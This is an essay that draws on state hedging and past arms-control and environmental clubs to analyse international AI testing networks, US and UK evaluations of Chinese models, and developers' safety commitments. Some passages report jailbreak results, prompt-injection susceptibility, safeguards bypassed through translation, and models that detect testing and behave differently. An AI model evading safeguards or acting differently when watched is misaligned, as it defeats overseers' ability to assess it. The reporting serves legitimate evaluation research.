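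Kuik (2008), in *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers*, divided hedging into five policies and compared how Malaysia and Singapore applied them to China.

| Policy | Aim | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic pragmatism | Profit from the rising power | Seven visits by Prime Minister Mahathir, with large business delegations | A trade agreement in 1979 |
| Binding engagement | Draw the power into institutions | Invited China to a regional ministers' meeting in 1991 | Engaged China through the ASEAN Regional Forum |
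| Limited bandwagoning | Side with the power on selected issues | Agreed with China in 1995 to reject outside interference in the Spratly Islands dispute | Rejected this policy |
| Dominance denial | Prevent any one power from dominating | Close relations with all the major powers | Support for a stable balance of power |
| Indirect balancing | Insure against danger without naming an enemy | Defence ties with the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore | Military precautions in case engagement fails |

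Economic pragmatism, binding engagement and limited bandwagoning bring benefits while relations with China are good, and dominance denial and indirect balancing limit the damage if relations turn bad. Kuik counts a government as hedging only if it both pursues the benefits and prepares for trouble.

A neutral state stays out of other states' alliances and wars, while a hedger may cooperate militarily with one rival or both. Kuik calls hedging "neutrality-plus" because the state also wants insurance and something to fall back on. Kuik (2024) points out in *Explaining Hedging* that Malaysia's defence partnership with the United States is much closer than the one with China, although Malaysia describes itself as equidistant from the two powers. Its diplomatic and development ties are broader with China than with the United States.

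### The objection that almost any policy counts

Jun Yan Chang argues in *Not between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* that the usual concept of hedging is unfalsifiable. Scholars have applied the label to Australia, Japan, India, South Korea and nearly every Southeast Asian state, and North Korea seems to be the only Asia-Pacific country they haven't applied it to. If trading with China and training with the American military is enough to count as hedging, almost all governments would qualify.

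Jürgen Haacke's *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* compares scholars' conclusions about which states in the region hedge. Lim and Cooper identified the region's hedging states as Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei, while Chen and Yang listed Malaysia, Singapore, Laos and Thailand. Only Singapore is on both lists.

Scholars also disagree about what evidence to look for. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) note that Kuik looks for a refusal to take sides, signs of both deference and defiance, and efforts to keep options open. Haacke proposes a stricter test with three parts. First, leaders must describe the great power's conduct as a risk that may grow, since a state that arms against what it sees as a present threat is balancing. Second, military preparations must be modest, such as surveillance and limited exercises. Third, the government must leave it unclear which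 side it would join if the threat became real. In a commentary for T.wai, he concludes that Malaysia and Indonesia hedge over the South China Sea, but that the verdict on Singapore, the one case on which other scholars agreed, might differ. Chang applies a similar test separately to military, political and economic policy. He does not count a defence tie with one power and a trade tie with the other as ambiguity.

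In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik (2026) calls hedging the most common behaviour of states that are not great powers when the future is uncertain. The concept can still be meaningful if the behaviour is common, but Chang's objection matters for judging whether hedging works, because if nearly every policy counts as hedging, no outcome could count as a failure. A more useful test is whether a state that lost its ties to one power could fall back on the other.

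### Southeast Asia between the United States and China

Singapore was probably able to hedge between the United States and China for most of the past three decades. From 1990 it let American forces use its bases, and it later built a pier large enough for their aircraft carriers. It also invested heavily in China, most visibly in an industrial park at Suzhou. In 1994 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) set up the ASEAN Regional Forum, which included both the United States and China.

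In December 1990 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, proposed an economic group of East Asian states that would leave out the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The United States objected strongly, and Japan, which Malaysia had hoped would lead the group, responded coolly. China eventually became the only major power to support it explicitly. Malaysia and China also initially wanted a smaller East Asia Summit, but it included Australia, New Zealand and India when it first met in 2005, and the United States joined in 2011.

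American opposition was probably a major reason the 1990 plan failed, but the United States did not oppose every group that excluded it. ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea have met as ASEAN Plus Three since 1997 without a comparable dispute. That forum began during a financial crisis, when its purpose was easy to understand, and its members also met the United States in other forums. A country may more readily accept being left out of a narrow group if it belongs to a broader one.

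#### What governments gained

Malaysia's trade with China rose from $2.4 billion in 1995 to $19.3 billion in 2004. China's total trade roughly quadrupled over the same period, so hedging cannot explain all of the increase. Hedging may also have made China more tolerant of Malaysia. When Malaysia built structures on two disputed reefs in 1999, the Philippines protested vehemently, but China responded mildly. Malaysia's foreign minister had visited Beijing just before construction began, though an analyst cited by Kuik could only guess whether he went to explain the project.

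Mahathir also gave a reason for restraint that is consistent with Jervis's argument: "If you identify a country as your future enemy, it becomes your present enemy". His government kept its defence ties with the West. Because it had formed them before China's rise and did not present them as a response to that rise, China had less reason to treat them as a new threat.

Goh (2007), in *Great Powers and Hierarchical Order in Southeast Asia*, credits the region's governments with helping to create an order in which the United States remained dominant and China ranked just below it. The United States would have been the stronger power anyway, so it is hard to say how much these governments contributed. Their forums also restrained China less than they had hoped. ASEAN and China agreed in 2002 to work towards a code of conduct for the South China Sea, but China began building artificial islands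 there in late 2013, while the two sides were still discussing the code. *Crafting Regional Identity and Peace through the ASEAN Way in Diplomacy* cautions against treating continued dialogue as successful management of a dispute.

#### Where the pressure to choose told

The Philippines moved away from hedging after China used force short of war. Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012, and the Philippines took China to arbitration the next year. In 2014 it agreed to give American forces access to its bases. President Duterte turned back towards Beijing in 2016, but his successor opened four more bases to the Americans in 2023. An election could evidently change the policy almost as much as Chinese pressure did.

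The dispute also damaged ASEAN. In July 2012 Cambodia, which held the chair and had close ties to China, would not accept a reference to the shoal, and the foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement for the first time in the association's 45 years. Goh observed in The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* that growing security cooperation against China had begun to look like balancing. According to Haacke, she still thought hedging was the region's most widespread strategy.

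But more recently, Khong Yuen Foong told the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) that Southeast Asia was starting to choose sides, moving away from the United States and towards China. He and Joseph Liow base this claim on an index that covers ten countries and twenty indicators from 1995 to 2024.

Opinion among the region's professionals is less settled. The Star's *Asean survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* (2026) reports that 52% of 2,008 people surveyed said ASEAN should side with China if it had to choose, while 48% preferred the United States. The year before, 52.3% had preferred the United States, and Malay Mail (2026) puts support for China at 50.5% in 2024. China did better in Thailand, a US treaty ally, while respondents in the Philippines and Vietnam, which have the sharpest maritime disputes with China, preferred the United States.

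The change may reflect views of Washington more than views of Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026) notes that more than half of those surveyed named US leadership as their greatest geopolitical concern. More respondents still worried about China's influence than welcomed it, according to Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia*. A forced choice also leaves out the answer most of these governments would give, that they want to work with both. Several states now take the same approach to the rival groups in AI.

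### The neutral states and the Helsinki Final Act

States hedge to protect their own interests, but states outside both camps can also help the rivals reach an agreement. The best-known example is the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose Final Act included the rule on announcing military manoeuvres.

The idea of a European security conference began as an attempt to leave a rival out. In February 1954 the Soviet Union proposed a European security treaty in which the United States would have been only an observer. The Western powers saw this as an attempt to separate Europe from America and refused. In May 1969 Finland, a neutral country, offered to host a conference and invited the United States and Canada as well as every European state. NATO had insisted on North American participation, and the Soviet Union accepted it in 1970.

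The negotiators divided their work into "baskets" for security, economic cooperation and humanitarian questions. According to Hakkarainen, each basket had its own committee at Geneva and subcommittees for narrower subjects, including one only for confidence-building measures. All 35 states took part as equals, formally outside their alliances, and decided by consensus. The effort took 22 months, according to the OSCE's *Crafting European security*.

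Switzerland, Austria, Sweden and Finland worked with Yugoslavia, Cyprus and Malta in what Swissinfo calls the neutral and non-aligned group. Their most important compromise concerned the humanitarian basket. Western governments wanted commitments on family reunification, travel and access to foreign newspapers. The Soviet Union wanted to make these subject to each country's own laws, which would have left it free to ignore them. In July 1974 the neutral states proposed a package that gave the Soviet Union its wording and kept the commitments the West wanted. The general principles would include each state's right to set its own laws and a duty to respect international obligations, and the humanitarian text would refer back to those principles.

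Sweden, Yugoslavia and Malta had their own interests at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. Sweden and Yugoslavia had no ally to warn them of an attack, so they pressed for more information about troop movements. Malta used the consensus rule to hold up the conference in 1975 until the other states accepted a passage on the Mediterranean.

Historians generally regard the neutrals as crucial, as Nuenlist notes in a chapter on their role as mediators. Zivotic (2025) credits Yugoslavia and its partners with helping to free the conference from confrontation between the blocs. However, some of the praise comes from participants, including a Swiss delegate who wrote a book about his country's contribution.

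Another explanation is détente, which Mutz (2016) treats as the key to how the conference came about. Moscow wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, West Germany had already signed treaties with its eastern neighbours, and both alliances expected to gain something, so the two sides might have found the compromise on their own.

The follow-up meeting in Madrid is a better test of the brokers because it took place after détente had broken down. It opened in November 1980, less than a year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The neutral and non-aligned states proposed a draft final document in December 1981, days after the Polish government had imposed martial law, and the talks soon stalled. They resumed in November 1982 and produced an agreement in September 1983, based largely on the neutrals' work. The brokers could not make the rivals agree, but they could keep a draft available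 until the rivals were ready to accept it.

### The missile club and China

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had no neutral broker, and it was created partly because of China. Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States set it up in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a 500 kg payload at least 300 km. It is an informal arrangement in which each member applies shared guidelines and a common list of controlled items through its own laws. According to the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime*, the founders saw China as both a particular threat and a target for their controls.

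The Americans later changed their minds, and in March 1998 a US official, John Holum, offered Beijing a path to full membership and greater access to American space technology. China wanted the technology, but not on the condition that it join. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported China's complaint that the group was a Western club imposing rules that China had no part in writing.

China moved towards the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) while still outside it. In November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. In August 2002 it issued export regulations that, according to DIIS, mirrored the regime's guidelines and control list. It opened talks with the members in February 2004. In June, according to Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004), its foreign ministry said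 the regime's chairman had promised "positive consideration". China applied to join soon afterwards.

The 34 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime met in Seoul in October 2004 and could not agree to admit China. At their next annual meeting, in Madrid in September 2005, they did not consider China's application. American and British officials explained that they still doubted whether China was carrying out its promises, according to an Arms Control Association article reposted by China Digital Times. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed the application as under review in April 2026.

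#### What happened to China's exports

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* credits China with tightening its controls and ending sales of complete missile systems, but says that Chinese organisations continued to supply sensitive technology. That credit may be too generous, because Newsweek reported in 2014 that China had sold DF-21 ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia in 2007. In 2023 and 2024 the United States sanctioned several Chinese companies that it accused of supplying Pakistan's missile programme.

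Chinese help for Pakistan's missiles began long before the regime refused China membership in 2004, so the refusal did not start it. *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime* did argue that leaving China out would encourage it to keep selling. But China took its largest steps towards the guidelines before the refusal and did not repeal its regulations afterwards. In 2011 *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still credited the regime with a "certain positive role" and acknowledged borrowing its guidelines. These facts show neither a marked hardening of China's position after the refusal nor much further progress.

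The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar club for nuclear exports, offers a rough comparison. Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* reported that China applied in January 2004, and the group admitted it that year. China later supplied Pakistan with two more power reactors. The United States said that the group's rules did not allow this, and China replied that an agreement made before it joined covered the sale. The two countries also quarrelled over exports to Pakistan under the rules of a club that had not admitted China, so China's interest in strengthening Pakistan against India probably influenced its exports more than membership did.

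When China made its promise in 2000, the United States waived sanctions on Chinese organisations for past missile sales and agreed to resume talks on launching American satellites. China may have made the promise to secure these concessions, to gain membership, or to look responsible.

The refusal kept China out of an exchange in which members tell one another which exports they have blocked, so that a buyer cannot simply try the next supplier. Admission also has drawbacks when a club decides by consensus. Once inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China used the consensus rule to hold up India's entry. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests that majority votes might replace consensus for some decisions, which would stop one member from blocking a candidate for political reasons.

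### How the Montreal Protocol widened

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave outsiders a clearer way to join. Any state could become a member by accepting the obligations, without an invitation from existing members. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed it that September, agreeing to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

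The treaty also penalised states that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later some products containing them. According to Brack, some negotiators later described the ban mainly as a way to get states to join, while others said they had wanted to stop CFC producers from moving to countries without controls.

The size of the club affects whether other countries join. Suppose a country earns 100 a year from exporting refrigerators, and converting its factories would cost 30 a year. If parties to the treaty buy a fifth of its exports, staying out costs it 20 in lost sales, so it stays out. If they buy half, staying out costs it 50, so it joins. To make the club large from the start, the founders required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption before the treaty could take effect.

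The penalties depended on conduct as well as membership. Under the treaty text on the United Nations Environment Programme's website, a meeting of the parties may exempt a non-party that complies with the controls and submits data to prove it. The parties applied this clause to Colombia in 1992, and it joined the following year. The treaty's restrictions on exporting technology to non-parties also did not cover equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes, so a non-party could still buy what it needed to comply. China had no similar option with the missile regime's members. It could adopt their guidelines, but they would not have been obliged to lift sanctions or admit it, whatever data it submitted.

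Trade penalties were only part of what persuaded countries to join. China and India stayed out at first and asked who would pay for the new technology. According to Gallagher, the parties added a financial mechanism in 1990 to encourage wider participation. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies were finding substitutes faster than many had expected. The penalties probably mattered most to countries that exported manufactured goods, such as South Korea, while the money mattered more to countries with large domestic markets.

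The treaty also never had to win over a rival its founders had shut out. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed in 1987, and the text let the Soviet Union count the output of factories already under construction. Most of the later members were developing countries that feared the cost, and money could address that fear more easily than it could a fear of military inferiority.

Even in environmental policy, trade measures have not drawn in every important state. Shepherd notes that the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste include similar measures, though their designs differ greatly. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste generally forbids trade with non-parties, yet the United States signed it in 1990 and has never ratified it. The convention allows separate agreements with outsiders, so American companies can still trade waste with many of its parties. Some proposals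 for AI agreements include trade penalties, but a leading AI power would have little reason to join if it could make similar side deals.

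## Joint testing of AI models by governments

Like the Missile Technology Control Regime, the testing network does not include China. But the network does not control exports, and most of its publications give advice on measuring what AI models can do. Whether Beijing has reason to see it as hostile depends on how the members came together, what they test, and what some of them do with test results on their own.

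### How the network began without China

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Britain had invited China despite considerable controversy. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. A year later, nine countries and the European Union founded the testing network without China.

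DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes China as "left out" of the network at the outset but gives no reason. Part of the reason may be that China had no national institute to represent it. Several Chinese groups were bidding for that role in 2024, and the China AI Safety and Development Association did not open until February 2025. This cannot fully explain China's absence, because France was a founding member and did not announce its own institute until January 2025, and China remained outside after its association opened. However, absence from the network is weak evidence that the members regard a country as a rival, since India also remained outside after announcing an institute in January 2025, and it has good relations with most of the members.

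### A new name and a narrower task

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain leads the effort to turn the members' discussions into written guidance.

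UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agreed in San Diego that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test and report how uncertain the results are. The members did not settle whether evaluations should rest on a risk model (a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm), which is a considerable gap for a group that began with safety institutes.

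The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document is written for independent evaluators and covers only tests that a computer can grade. For fair comparison, it advises evaluators to always grade different models' answers in the same way, but it allows them to use different prompts. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is.

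The document leaves out several kinds of test that matter for severe risks:

- tests of AI agents;
- red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of whether a model makes a person better at a task, including a harmful one.

The members plan to give agents particular attention next.

Domestic politics in the United States probably explain the network's new name better than a wish to reassure China does. By the summer of 2025 the Trump administration had renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also removed the word "safety". Australian accounts of the network's two exercises that year list nine participants, not including the United States. Then, in December, CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards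 and Technology (NIST), which has traditionally focused on measurement, so the network's new mandate suited it well. This sequence does not show that the new name kept the United States in the network, because American officials may already have decided to stay and then asked for a name they could defend at home.

A technical mandate ought to look less threatening from outside, and Chinese evaluators can read the guidance. But two months after the name change, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese official who read this would have learned that the network's most powerful member wanted to use it against governments like his own, and the new name is unlikely to have reassured him.

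### What the members tested together

After a pilot, the members ran one exercise on languages and another on agents. Singapore, Japan and Britain led both, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. (A notice from Japan AISI, *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, counts ten countries.)

The language exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili, anyone with a translator can get around its safeguards. No single institute has the language skills to check this properly, so it is well suited to joint testing.

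The agent exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Testers have to examine each step an agent takes as well as its final answer, because it might book the right flight but send the customer's card details to a stranger along the way. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) stresses that the main aim was improving methods, "not ranking models".

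Neither Australian summary includes scores, the number of tests, the names of the models or who chose them, so it is unclear whether any of the models were Chinese. A joint exercise that doesn't rank developers is unlikely to offend them or their governments. Individual members ran the tests that did single out Chinese models.

### American tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. In July 2026 CAISI tested one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, jointly with its British counterpart.

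| Published | Chinese model | Tester | Selected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | CAISI | On software and cyber tasks, the best US model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Scored 40.0 on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, against 73.5 for GPT-5 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About eight months behind the frontier |
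| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | CAISI and UK AISI | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models |

DeepSeek could have used some findings from CAISI's evaluation to make its models safer. Using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around safeguards, CAISI got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI could have taken these findings to DeepSeek as a shared problem. Instead, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

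CAISI also measured how often Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's views. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, a measure CAISI calls the "CCP alignment score". This is useful to anyone who relies on such a model for news. As a safety test, however, it sets a standard that Chinese developers cannot legally meet, because Chinese rules require them to prevent politically sensitive output. Beijing is likely to see the whole evaluation as political if a score like this appears beside results on hacking.

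CAISI may since have changed its practice. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in an August letter to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate their output. But this change may also have removed the most provocative part of the evaluations.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is more restrained, covering only cyber ability and describing the limits of its evidence. The two institutes estimated the model's overall ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in these tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 of them on average. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The testers switched off some safeguards on the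 American models to measure their maximum ability, so the comparison shows which models are more capable, but not which are safer in the form the public uses. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Who tests a model, and when, sends a signal that even careful wording cannot remove. On 17 July, President Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Six days later, without a Chinese partner, two Western governments published their findings on a Chinese model. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the file that lets anyone run it, by 27 July. Nobody could recall the weights once people had downloaded them, so a joint test in the last few days before release might have done some practical good.

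Published scores can also affect the AI race. American policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro was one such estimate. Kimi K3 then ranked near the top in public comparisons of general ability, and Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* described a panic in Washington. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that learn the race is close cut back on safety to win. On cyber ability, however, the joint test found a wider gap than the headlines implied. Publishing that result may have calmed American officials a little, but it could equally have encouraged Chinese officials to catch up.

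A government that wanted its tests of foreign models to reassure other countries could show the results to the developer first and publish its own companies' failures on the same tests. Publishing those failures would be a credible sign of good faith because it would hurt firms the government wants to succeed. Chinese officials would have read DeepSeek's 94% result differently if it had been published with an equally blunt description of an American model's weaknesses.

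### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of existing organisations. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues argue that this structure spared the government from having to choose one of them over the others. The association's leaders credibly claim official support, though its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Tsinghua plays the central role, and several of the people behind the association, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe.

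When the Carnegie study appeared in June 2025, the association represented China abroad but left testing to its members. A foreign institute that wanted to compare results would therefore have had to work with a member such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Three members ran safety tests, including some on whether models could help users make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear.

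By July 2026 the association was paying more attention to testing. It held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for more than 70 people, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. Yao presented Tsinghua's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and participants discussed how countries might recognise one another's standards. This comes from the organisers' own account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. The account describes research by member organisations but does not indicate that the association tests models itself or can require a developer to submit one. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* had observed in 2025 that the association faced obstacles to turning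 its ambition into influence.

### Which safety work rivals can share

China could take part in some of the network's work at little risk to either side, but other parts would expose secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of research by whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

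| Area | What could go wrong | A safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself; a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Check only agreed facts, and develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols and standards | Governments bend the rules to favour their own companies | Write down what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses shared computers to build a dangerous system, or plants a flaw in them | Share software for running tests |
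| Evaluations | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or what they know about cyberattacks | Test harmless abilities, and study what makes a test reliable |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation. Verification can be limited to confirming a claim that a country has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let states fly over one another's territory only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols, including companies' published safety frameworks, mostly record existing knowledge, so a common definition of an AI incident, for example, would reveal little sensitive information.

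Evaluations are harder to share because the techniques that reveal an ability can also strengthen it. Researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. A tester who shares a better technique like this may help a rival improve its models. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress towards it.

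The paper's ranking is based on reasoning about examples, and it does not weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area against the risks. It also omits the danger that Stafford and colleagues modelled, in which a safer technology encourages both rivals to use it more recklessly. A safety method could have that effect without leaking anything. This danger seems smaller for verification, which shows what a rival is doing but does not make a powerful model safer to deploy.

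### Sharing the method but keeping the questions

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute both want to know whether new models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Neither will show the other its best questions, because good questions of this kind point to the steps an attacker would find hardest. They can still agree on which ability to measure, how many questions to ask, how many attempts a model gets and how to grade a partly correct answer.

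To check that they apply the method in the same way, both institutes first use it to test the same openly available model on harmless biology questions. Each draws 200 questions at random from a shared pool. If the model's true score is about 65%, their results would rarely differ by more than nine points by chance. Scores of 62% and 65% would therefore be reassuring, but 62% and 78% would suggest that the institutes were prompting or grading differently. Each institute then writes its own dangerous questions, tests its own country's models and tells the other only whether the result crossed an agreed threshold.

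In a piece written for the network and summarised by AISI, the Canadian institute recommends a similar division. It says evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive test sets and details of successful jailbreaks. Such an arrangement would suit the US and China's plan to exchange testing practices.

The exchange would not stop a government from cheating. An institute that wanted its country's models to look harmless could write secret questions so hard that no model would cross the threshold. To rule this out, each side would have to let the other test its models with questions that stay hidden. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private, but these are far from anything two rival governments would trust. Until rival governments trust such environments, the exchange would help honest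 institutes learn from each other but could not prove compliance.

### Scientific meetings that include both sides

Scientists from China and the West already work together on questions that come before testing, such as what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. After Bletchley, Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on both. The interim edition of May 2024 was a joint effort of 30 countries, including the United States and China. Chinese scientists advised on the first full edition in January 2025, and a member of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, helped write it.

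Singapore hosts a companion effort that sets research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in May. Its steering committee included Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, along with Yao and three other scientists from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also took part, as did researchers from several of the Chinese association's founders. No contributor is listed as working for CAISI.

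In the consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by sharing. They compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. Their examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk and some ways of verifying claims. They also include risk evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues had considered harder to share. The two papers are not independent evidence, because the consensus cites the earlier one for this idea, and Bucknall and Bengio contributed to both.

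Some models can now recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. This is one of the research problems in the consensus, and it concerns every testing institute. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found this behaviour so often in one Anthropic model that it concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence about the model's real aims. Chinese and American institutes would both gain from better testing methods, and could work on them without revealing dangerous test questions.

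Bengio and colleagues call their document a scientific consensus and not a policy document, so its contributors did not promise to test or withhold anything. The gatherings keep people in contact without binding their governments, as the unofficial nuclear meetings between American and Chinese experts do. Singapore helped lead the network's exercises and then brought Chinese and Western scientists together, so its membership in the network has not stopped it from working with both sides.

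### Is the network a bloc?

The first question for judging a group was whether entry depends on political alignment or on a stated criterion. The network's announcements from December 2025 to July 2026 list the members but give no condition for joining. Kenya and Singapore belong without being American treaty allies, but a Chinese institute could not tell from the announcements what it would have to do to qualify. The Montreal Protocol was much clearer about the conditions for joining.

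The second question, whether the network shuts out an obvious rival, has no certain answer. China is not a member, and DigiChina's phrase "left out" suggests that the founders chose this, but it does not show that China asked to join. On the third question, the network does not look like an alliance, because its guidance is voluntary and none of these announcements mentions a duty to help another member against China.

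The fourth question, whether the joint work is tied to measures that deny technology to the rival, is the hardest to answer. The network itself imposes no restrictions, but some of its members control chip exports, and six of the ten have signed a joint declaration on AI supply chains. The network also faces pressure to connect testing with restrictions. An article in Just Security, published the month after the Kimi K3 test, proposed extending the network's work into standing joint assessments among close partners, arguing in part that shared evidence would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions on Chinese AI as American protectionism. If the members adopted that plan, China would have good reason to see the network's safety tests as part of an effort to deny it technology.

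## Safety commitments by AI developers across rival countries

Governments mostly test models with the developers' permission, so companies' promises matter at least as much as governments'. Developers in the United States, China and several other countries made a set of promises in Seoul in May 2024, and Chinese companies made a separate set that December.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe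 the safeguards that would keep the risk below them. If no safeguard could do that, it would not develop or deploy the model. It would publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold details from the public to protect commercial secrets. The commitments include no penalties and appoint nobody to judge whether a company has complied. They also give each company's home government a role in advising on thresholds and receiving information too sensitive to publish. An American and a Chinese developer could therefore both comply while setting quite different limits and each sharing sensitive information with its own government.

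Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese one. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute came from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. The UK government drew attention to the Chinese and Emirati companies in its press release. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese firms too, and doubts that they stayed away for lack of interest. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined days before the Paris summit. Nvidia and Magic, both American, joined at the same time, bringing the total to 20.

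### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

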